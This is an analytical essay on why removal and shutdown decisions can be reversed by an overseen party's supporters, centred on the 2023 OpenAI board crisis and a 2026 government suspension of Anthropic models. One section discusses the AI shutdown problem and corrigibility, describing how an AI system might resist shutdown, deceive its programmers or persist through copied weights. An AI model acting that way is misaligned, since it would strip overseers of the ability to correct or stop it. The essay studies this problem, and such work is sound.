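# When the Supporters of an Overseen System Can Undo Its Overseer's Decision

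## What it takes for an oversight decision to hold

For most organisations and products, somebody has a recognised right to stop them. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, a regulator can ban a product, and the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can switch it off. But these decisions do not always hold. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, under pressure from employees and investors, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors responsible were due to leave. The dismissal was nonetheless lawful. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the law firm WilmerHale's findings, the firm concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion".

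### The three steps of a removal

A removal is a decision to dismiss, ban, withdraw or switch off, and it holds only if three steps succeed. First, someone with the right to make the decision makes it. Second, the decision takes effect, so that the executive hands over control or the computers stop. Third, it stays in effect for as long as the person or body that made it wants. Laws, bylaws and contracts settle who may take the first step. They may also oblige other people to respect the outcome, but that obligation works only if those people comply or someone makes them. The second and third steps therefore depend on labour, money, equipment and the will to enforce, which a legal right does not supply.

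OpenAI's board completed two of the three steps. On the day of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over as interim chief executive "effective immediately", and she did. The announcement also referred to a "seamless transition". WilmerHale later found that the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company, which suggests they had given the third step little thought.

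A legal right makes an oversight decision valid if somebody takes it, but does not ensure that anybody will. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous activity, recounts the death of a man whose shirt caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Anybody present had the authority to press the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. Directors can hesitate too. Less than two months before Altman's dismissal, an interviewer asked OpenAI director Helen Toner whether she would really use her power to halt the company's most ambitious research, and she demurred, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

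The second step can fail when one party has the right to decide and another has the means to act. This was the situation on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the order but announced that the company was complying. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for every customer. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models and carried it out.

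Perez argues that nobody should count on such an arrangement. With AI systems that act on their own, the party with legal authority may lack the technical means to stop them, the party best placed to see the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from continued operation may not want to interrupt it. The study also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and autonomous systems. These proportions are rough, since two language models coded the incidents and the database includes only reported ones, but they do show that a party can have the authority to stop a system without the capacity, or the capacity without the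 authority.

The law covers the third step even less. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully settles when a halted system may start again.

### The parties and their overlapping roles

Four parties take part in a removal. The overseer is the person or body with the recognised right to correct, remove or shut something down. The overseen system is whatever that right covers, such as an executive and the company he or she runs, a product, or an AI model. Supporters are people or organisations that want the overseen system kept and that control something the overseer needs, such as labour, money, computing power or votes. A customer who misses a banned product but can do nothing about it counts here as a bystander. The fourth party is the people who must carry out the decision, such as managers, officials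 or engineers.

With an AI system, this last group can be large. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay responding to the OpenAI affair, describes what an engineer would have had to do to switch off GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. ChatGPT was only one of the services that used it. Other companies' software reached the model through several separate interfaces, and by the essay's estimate, dozens of systems in different data centres might have been involved. Microsoft also ran its own GPT-4 service, so a decision by OpenAI's board to switch off the model would have needed the cooperation of Microsoft, which had its own customers to consider.

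One person can hold several of these roles. Ilya Sutskever worked under Altman as OpenAI's chief scientist and was also one of the directors who dismissed him. Three days later, he signed the employees' letter that threatened mass resignation unless the board stepped down. Murati, whom the board had chosen to carry out the decision, wanted Altman rehired. A company can also hold several roles. In June 2026, Anthropic oversaw its models, was part of what the US government was overseeing, and had to carry out the government's order.

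The overlaps matter because they let some supporters act directly, while supporters on the outside have to put pressure on somebody else. A supporter responsible for the removal can stop carrying it out, and one who sits on the board can vote.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is the undoing of a removal after somebody has made it. It takes three forms.

- **Reinstatement.** The overseer takes its own decision back, as OpenAI's board did when it agreed to rehire Altman.
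- **Replacing the overseer.** Supporters change who holds the right to decide: Newsday noted in its coverage of a 2026 trial that Toner and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, were themselves ousted when Altman returned.
- **Non-compliance or non-enforcement.** The decision stands on paper while people ignore it or the authorities leave it unenforced, as would happen if a government banned an AI model and everybody with a copy went on running it.

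Two of these forms combined at OpenAI, where Altman was reinstated and the board was changed. Reinstatement alone would have left the same directors free to dismiss him again. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board, WRAL TechWire reported. A second dismissal would therefore have needed votes from new directors.

A removal can also lapse with no supporters involved. In 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay sixteen hours after release, because users had learned to make it produce offensive messages. About a week later, according to *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, the company accidentally put it back online during testing. The third step failed, but through a clerical error that was quick to fix.

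Supporters often exert their influence before any decision exists, which can look like reversal but is not. The forum post *Why can’t you just turn it off?*, written during the OpenAI affair, treated European governments' lobbying to exempt general-purpose AI models from regulation as part of the same pattern. The motive may well be the same, but successful lobbying leaves no removal to undo, so it bears on whether overseers decide and is little evidence of whether their decisions last. Refusing a voluntary request is not reversal either. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but those requests were not yet a removal.

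It is also not a reversal when a court overturns a decision on an appeal that the rules allow, because the court's power to review comes from the same rules as the overseer's power to decide. Quartz reported that a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked for Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lose their positions. A jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and Musk announced an appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). If the court had ordered the two men out and a higher court had let them back in, the system of oversight would have been working as designed.

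The hardest distinction is between a reversal forced by supporters and an overseer changing its mind on new evidence. Two checks help. The first is whether new evidence bearing on the original reason emerged between the decision and its reversal. The second is whether the overseer would have acted on that evidence if supporters had had nothing to withhold. OpenAI's board fails the first check because it decided to rehire Altman on 21 November 2023, and the new board's committee did not engage WilmerHale to investigate until 8 December.

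The order against Fable 5 is harder to classify. The government issued it because of a reported method of getting round the model's safeguards, and lifted the restrictions eighteen days later, on 30 June. In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested the safeguards. The company's own tests also found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. All of this bears directly on the reason for the order, but the two sides also bargained. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, staff time and computing power, and Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility could have endangered. The government disclosed no specific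 finding against which to weigh the two explanations. Because the alleged defect was repaired before general access was restored, the episode looks more like a change of mind than a reversal, though not purely so.

### What it means to shut down an AI model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that calculates with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of AI models, describes the weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. The developer produces them by training, a long automatic process that adjusts them using large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users have neither, so they send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back.

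Shutting a model down can accordingly mean several things, and they differ in how easily somebody can undo them.

The mildest step is to end access, which means the model's owner stops answering requests from one customer or from everybody. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models that companies host for others, sets out a scale that runs from slowing down a user's requests, through suspending a customer and retiring a version of the model with notice, to closing the whole platform. Retirement is routine. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model and has committed to preserving the weights afterwards. Users can't reach a model retired this way, but the company could bring it back. The June 2026 order also only ended access, and Fable 5 was available again the day after the restrictions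 were lifted.

A more thorough method is to stop the computers that run the model. This halts copies working inside the company as well as those serving customers. The shutdown lasts until somebody loads the weights onto a machine again.

Deleting a model's weights is the only form of shutdown that people cannot undo if they later change their minds, and even then only if no other copy exists. Whether other copies exist depends largely on the developer's earlier choices. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises that such releases are irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Deleting the developer's own files may then achieve very little.

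None of these measures can undo what has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, accepts that switching off a model is a practical safeguard when it runs on known equipment, but notes that this may not stop a process that has spread to other systems, or reverse the consequences where people have already acted on the model's output.

### Corrigibility, and what it leaves open

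Research on shutting down AI has mostly focused on a different obstacle, the system itself. A system with a goal might resist being switched off because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. The opposite disposition is called corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown and does not undermine the means of either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such a system to a person who is corrigible in the everyday sense, able to be corrected or reformed.

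The standard definition of a corrigible system comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Thorstad (2026) restates its four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes. *Human Control* (2023) judged that no algorithm developed by then met all four conditions. How much danger follows is disputed, and Thorstad contends that the usual arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance need further assumptions and evidence.

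All four conditions describe how the system behaves towards its programmers. They do not cover a customer who threatens to cancel a contract, an engineer who declines to cut the power, or a stranger with a copy of the weights. An AI model could conceivably meet every condition and still be running a week after its developer decided to switch it off, because people wanted it back. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* drew this lesson from Altman's return, arguing that the button had worked but "the board was pressured into unpushing it".

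The comparison drew immediate objections. One commenter under *Why can't you just turn it off?* replied that the board had tried to turn off a company, which is not what people mean by turning off an AI. Another suggested that the directors failed because they showed the staff no proof of serious wrongdoing, and that with such proof things might have gone very differently. Both objections are reasonable, and one case is not enough to settle them. They leave two questions to pursue through other cases and theory: when a removal holds, and whether a system's willingness to accept shutdown settles whether anyone can actually shut it down.

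## Formal authority and real authority

People who had no part in removing someone can sometimes undo the removal. Philosophers noticed this about governments long before economists noticed it about companies, and both distinguished two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, set out in law, bylaws or a contract. Real authority is effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had full formal authority over Altman's job but, as it turned out, little real authority.

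### Rulers, managers and the people who obey them

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why people obey their rulers when the governed far outnumber those who govern, and so always have force on their side. He answered that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", in tyrannies as well as in free states. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to win over the soldiers he used to control them.

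The opinions Hume had in mind are beliefs that government is useful, that certain people have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and self-interest add to these beliefs but cannot replace them. A tyrant alone has only the strength of one man, so anyone who fears him fears what other people will do on his orders, and that fear depends on a guess about what those people think.

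Such support can cover one kind of decision but not another. In *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume observed that the sultan could take the life or fortune of any individual but would not be allowed to impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack individuals' lives and fortunes. Similarly, if a company's directors have seen their budgets and appointments go unchallenged for years, they have still learned very little about whether they could dismiss a popular chief executive.

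Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, made a similar argument about management in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). On his account, an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. That person has to understand the order, believe that it is compatible with the organisation's purpose and with their own interests as a whole, and be able to carry it out. Most orders fall within what Barnard called the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an employee will follow without questioning them. The zone is wider for people who gain a lot from belonging to the organisation. Colleagues also help to maintain it, since most of them want the organisation to work and disapprove of anyone who refuses a reasonable order.

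The dismissal of a well-liked executive can fall outside the zone for two reasons, if employees think it damages both the organisation's purpose and their own prospects. Peer pressure may then work against the overseer, because the colleagues who would normally frown on disobedience also oppose the order.

Barnard's word "indifference" suggests that people comply because they do not much care. Dubnick (2014), in *Barnard's Regret*, proposes ethical acceptance as a better description, meaning that members go along with what the institution needs because they think they should. An overseer that relies on indifference has to keep the personal burden of its decisions low, while one that relies on ethical acceptance may be able to carry through a very burdensome decision if it gives good reasons.

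Hume and Barnard argued from history and experience, and neither offered a way to predict how much acceptance a given decision needs. Economists later modeled parts of the problem.

### When a superior rubber-stamps

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) did much to popularize the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" in economics. It models a superior, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects, as with a board of directors and its management. There are several possible projects, and they all look alike at first. For each party, at least one is bad enough that neither would choose blindly.

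1. The superior and the subordinate each investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Either can raise the probability by working harder, at an increasing cost.
2. A subordinate who has learned the values recommends the project he likes best. One who has learned nothing admits it.
3. A superior who has learned the values picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends.
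4. A superior who has learned nothing approves the recommendation if there is one, and otherwise does nothing.

The last step is the rubber stamp, and it is perfectly rational. Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the two parties' interests agree. Since *αB* is more than nothing, approving beats refusing. Her expected payoff is therefore

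*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her investigation.

Formal and real authority can diverge widely. For example, if the superior is informed 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 70 percent, she chooses the project in 20 percent of cases. He effectively chooses it in 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7), and in the remaining 24 percent no project goes ahead. Although she has the right to decide every time, he picks about three quarters of the projects that go ahead.

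Aghion and Tirole then describe several conditions that shift real authority downwards. A superior who oversees too many activities has less time to learn about each. Urgency discourages investigation, because investigating causes delay. If several owners share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others. Directors who wait for the annual report before taking an interest usually have to accept it as it stands. A part-time board overseeing a fast-moving company could face all of these problems at once.

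The subordinate may also prefer to keep the superior ignorant. If she becomes informed, he gets her favourite project, which is worth a fraction *β* as much to him as his own favourite. If she stays ignorant, he gets his own favourite with probability *e*. He therefore gains from helping her investigate only if *β* is greater than *e*, so a capable subordinate (high *e*) whose aims differ from hers (low *β*) has good reason to tell her little.

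A superior should not always try to regain control, because the more often she overrules the subordinate, the less reason he has to look for good projects. She has to give up some control if she wants him to show initiative. One compromise in the paper lets the subordinate go ahead without approval, while the superior keeps the right to stop him later but loses something by using it. She then intervenes only when more than that loss is at stake. Aghion and Tirole mention the impeachment of a president as an example, and the dismissal of a chief executive works in much the same way.

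The model can explain why a board fails to notice that it should act, but not why a board that has decided to act has to back down. In the model, an informed superior always gets her way, because the subordinate's only advantage is knowledge. He has no reason to quit, since the model assumes that her choice never leaves him worse off than if nothing had happened. Aghion and Tirole point out that quitting would be a natural addition to the model if her favourite project could hurt him badly. A removal often hurts the people below in this way.

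### Decision rights on loan

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy came closer to that problem in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They argued that inside a firm the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any authority the subordinate has is "loaned, not owned". A boss may promise to let a division manager's choices stand, but no court will hold her to it, and she will keep the promise only while she gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Unlike the superior who rubber-stamps out of ignorance, she may knowingly allow a decision that is bad for her, to protect an arrangement that benefits her over time.

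Let *T* be what the boss would save by overturning a decision, *G* the yearly gain from having a manager who trusts her and works harder as a result, and *r* the interest rate. She leaves the decision alone if *T* is no greater than *G*/*r*, the present value of those future gains. If the yearly gain is 5 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the future gains are worth 50, so she will accept a decision that costs her 30 but overturn one that costs her 60. The model implies that what the boss knows also affects how strongly she is tempted to break her word.

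Baker, Gibbons and Murphy put the party that can overturn decisions at the top of the organisation. When supporters force a reversal, that party is below the overseer or outside the organisation. The central idea still applies. A board's decisions stand as long as the people who can undo them prefer to let them stand, though the conditions on which they do so are different.

A boss can overturn a decision by saying no, and she loses little at the time by doing so. Employees and investors usually have no right to say no. They have to withhold their labour or money, which means losing wages, shares or a working relationship. Fighting a decision makes sense for them only if they would lose more by accepting it than by fighting it, including the long-run benefits of a board that can do its job. Most decisions come nowhere near that threshold, so a board can spend years making decisions that everybody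 obeys and come to believe that its power doesn't depend on employees and investors.

Supporters are most likely to stop deferring to the board over a removal, which is also when the board most needs their deference. A removal may hurt them more than any other decision they ever have to accept, and the long-run benefits of respecting the board look small to anyone who thinks the removal will wreck the organisation.

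The overseer also has nobody to agree terms with. A manager can ask the boss for a promise and judge from experience whether she keeps it, but a board faces hundreds of people who have promised nothing and whose actions depend partly on what they expect of each other. The overseer does have an advantage that the manager lacks, because supporters cannot simply declare its decision void. They need it to give in, lose its seat, or be left in control of something that no longer matters. An overseer willing to bear the loss can refuse, so the size of the loss is important.

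### What the board still controls if the staff leave

The economics of debt offers a way to estimate it. In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (a 1991 working paper, published as a journal article in 1994), Hart and Moore consider an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money for a project that also needs his own skills. He can pledge machines and buildings as security but not his skills, because he is free to quit. As Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) put it in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*, nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm in exchange for finance. If the entrepreneur quits, the investor gets only the physical assets.

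This limits what any contract can achieve. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 10 in each period and its assets would be worth nothing to anyone else. The entrepreneur can credibly promise to hand over 8 for a single period, because if he refuses at the end, the investor can seize the whole 10. But he cannot credibly promise 8 in each of two periods, because when the second period begins, he can threaten to leave and bargain his share up from 2 to 5. The contract for the second period is valid, but it gives the investor no more than bargaining would have given without it.

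The same reasoning applies to a board that controls a company's assets. Suppose a company is worth 86 with its staff and 10 without them. The 10 might consist of equipment, cash and patents. The board has formal authority over the whole company, but it securely controls only the 10, because the other 76 exists only as long as the staff choose to come to work.

"Secure" here means what the board keeps if negotiations fail. The board may well get more if they succeed. In Hart and Moore's bargaining model, the party that holds the assets receives the larger of what the assets would fetch alone and half of what the project is worth as a going concern. The board would receive 43. But that result assumes that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the assets. If another employer would give the staff terms worth 60, and the same bargaining rule also protects that alternative, the board's share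 falls to 26. If the alternative is worth 76, the board gets only the secure 10. An outside offer can therefore weaken a board even if the board keeps all its assets, as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees did.

In a removal, the staff are bargaining over a decision, not money, so the more useful quantity is how much value the company would lose if the board refused to back down. If everyone would leave, that loss is 76, and the board should stand firm only if it expects the executive to do more harm than that. If enough people would stay to keep the company worth 60, the loss falls to 26. A board whose duty is to protect the public might rationally accept either loss when a board that answers only to shareholders would not.

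Control of the assets may be enough for an overseer that wants to stop an activity, but one that wants the organisation to continue without the person it removed needs the staff much more. If dangerous work cannot continue without the company's laboratory, a board can stop it by locking the laboratory, however many people resign. Hart and Moore's entrepreneur likewise can do nothing without the assets. But locking the laboratory achieves little if the staff can find an equivalent one elsewhere.

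### Overseers that never act

Formal authority is hard to distinguish from real authority when it goes unused. Two boards could have the same record of ten years without a dismissal for different reasons. One is content with its executives. The other has wanted to dismiss the chief executive since the third year but expects the staff to force it to reverse the decision.

Aghion and Tirole recognised a version of this problem in measuring real authority. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is misleading if subordinates do not propose what they expect to be rejected. An overseer can similarly hold back from decisions it expects to be undone. It might also fail to act because it knows too little, or because it is deliberately building a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which the paper distinguishes from rubber-stamping. Helen Toner's reluctance, before Altman's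 dismissal, to say whether she would use the board's power could fit several of these explanations.

How hard an overseer investigates is better evidence than how often it acts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, becoming informed raises the superior's expected payoff from *αeB* to *B*, a gain of (1 − *αe*)*B*. The model assumes that her decision will hold. If it holds only with probability *h*, and a reversal leaves her where she would have been had she learned nothing, the gain shrinks to *h*(1 − *αe*)*B*. An overseer that thinks its decisions have an even chance of surviving therefore has half as much reason to investigate. An overseer that expects to be reversed may stay uninformed, and then it lacks both the power to act and the knowledge that it should.

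Low effort alone is weak evidence that a board is resigned, since a board that rightly trusts its executives will not investigate much either. But a trusting board should start asking questions after a scandal, while a resigned one has little reason to. Suppose the subordinate is informed 70 percent of the time and a scandal cuts the agreement between the two sides' interests, *α*, from 0.9 to 0.2. For an overseer confident that its decisions will hold, the gain from investigating rises from 0.37*B* to 0.86*B*. For one that gives its decisions a one-in-ten chance of holding, the gain rises only from 0.037*B* to 0.086*B*. Minutes, legal advice and abandoned drafts could provide more direct evidence, though outsiders rarely see them in time.

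### Measuring dependence in advance

A sceptic can object that real authority can be identified only after the event. If the only evidence that a board lacked real authority is that it lost, then explaining the loss by that lack is circular. This is a good objection, and it applies to much casual talk about who "really" runs a company. Aghion and Tirole called measurement the key issue and left most of it to later work.

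The solution is to measure the overseer's dependence on others before any conflict begins. This requires finding out who holds the things the overseer needs for its decision to last, and how fast it could replace them. Somebody could look up both facts. Suppose the company worth 86 in the earlier example has enough cash to survive three months of disruption. If it could replace its accountants in one month and its specialist engineers in nine, the accountants cannot force a reversal by leaving, but the engineers probably can. The engineers may not be able to if they must give six months' notice and the board can find their replacements in the meantime, or if a second team already knows the work.

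Aghion and Tirole suggest other organisational features that bear on real authority and can be seen in advance, such as the number of subordinates per superior, the concentration of ownership and the number of layers of supervision. They also note that lawyers already make judgments of this kind. When a company harms outsiders, some legal scholars want directors, parent companies and creditors to bear more of the liability if they had few other activities, because they could then have controlled the company more closely. Such a judgment does not require an open conflict between the parties to show who was in charge.

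Measured this way, the idea can be tested. Evidence against it would include a removal that collapsed even though the overseer could easily have replaced everyone who objected, or a series of removals that held even though the overseer depended entirely on people determined to undo them.

Dependence sets only an upper limit on what supporters can do. Engineers who could bring a company down in a week may not leave, because they dislike their chief executive, accept the board's reasons, or doubt that anyone else will walk out with them. Two boards could each have 76 at stake and dismiss equally popular executives, yet the staff might walk out at one company and only grumble at the other.

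## The threat to leave: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Supporters who want a removal reversed can threaten to leave, that is, to withdraw their labour, money or custom unless the overseer gives way. OpenAI's employees made such a threat on 20 November 2023, and the board gave way the next day. For two years, most of what the public knew about those days came from leaks and social media. Better evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, and the main participants testified under oath. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The witnesses also had reputations to defend and, in some cases, billions of dollars at stake.

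### The board's power and its reasons

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the group, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. The charity had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. Its bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the for-profit side but had no seat on the board. It had a right to approve what a 2019 internal memo called "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Nothing reported from the memo suggests that this right covered the choice of chief executive.

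OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. In his sworn testimony of October 2025, the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Outsiders would have had no sign during that year that a director wanted Altman gone.

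Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for firing Altman, but saw "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). One example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner and McCauley learned of from Twitter posts. Altman said that OpenAI had released it as a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

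The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She made similar complaints in recorded testimony at the trial, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever sent the memo in an email that disappears after reading, and did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer put it to him that business associates had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About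 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported.

### From the vote to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's (2026) report for The Verge, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They told Murati that night. The next day she telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. At noon in California the board informed Altman and published its announcement. The only reason the board gave was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

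Brockman, who had lost his seat on the board but not his job, resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers did the same. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

Microsoft spent Saturday preparing for that possibility. By evening its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Over the weekend, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival company that would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

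OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission.

By Sunday, Murati was trying to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. In a statement, the directors stood by their decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her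 and remained convinced, and that she was "hoping Satya [Nadella] can help undo this". Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Murati's name was first on the list. The most precise count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 percent. Field puts the number at more than 750, perhaps because people kept adding their names.

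Sutskever signed as well. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that day that he had announced he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. He had deliberately stayed off the internet over the weekend and at first did not know about the revolt, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He told the court why he had changed sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

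After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. The three kept their full legal power until they agreed to give it up.

They did so on Tuesday 21 November, after negotiations over who would replace them. Altman consulted Microsoft about candidates by text message. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. At the trial he acknowledged objecting because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but said the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported. Late that night OpenAI announced Altman's return, which most accounts date to 22 November. Fortune (2023) reported that the new board consisted of D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US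 Treasury secretary.

The old directors won some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom he considered "so mercurial". Altman grumbled about the terms but told Microsoft's executives he would accept them to save the company.

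### The review of the dismissal

WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024 and found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI then put him back on the board.

That phrase means only that the directors could properly have kept Altman, not that their complaints were false or that dismissing him was unreasonable. OpenAI's summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause.

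OpenAI published only this summary, so outsiders cannot judge how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The firm's clients, Taylor and Summers, had also gained their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. When asked about this in his deposition, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the review to assess its integrity.

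### What made the threat strong

Resigning would have cost OpenAI's employees their pay and, in many cases, shares they had been promised but did not yet own. Microsoft was prepared to make up for both. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on the whole team at roughly 25 billion dollars. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to 29 billion from his testimony at the trial. The lower figure averages about 32 million dollars for each of the 770 employees, although the actual sums would have varied enormously. Other employers were interested too. On Monday Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had his own AI company.

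Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's best reply to the threat, which was that a board answering to a charitable mission can, in principle, let its company collapse. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would lead many of the same people in much the same work, at a company over which the charity had no authority. By holding out, the directors could have lost their influence over the work without stopping it. In the terms of Hart and Moore's analysis of debt, the staff no longer needed the assets that the board controlled.

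Employees also stood to gain directly from Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, and the dismissal put the deal at risk. Outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value their OpenAI shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation that the chapter puts at 80 billion dollars, up from 29 billion the year before.

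OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers as well as its money. Altman had once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut the company off from its servers, the work would be "effectively paralyzed". The reported evidence does not show that Microsoft threatened to do this, and Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. But any new chief executive would have needed Microsoft's goodwill, and the dismissal had already strained it. "Surprises are bad," Nadella said on the Monday, in an interview covered by *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023).

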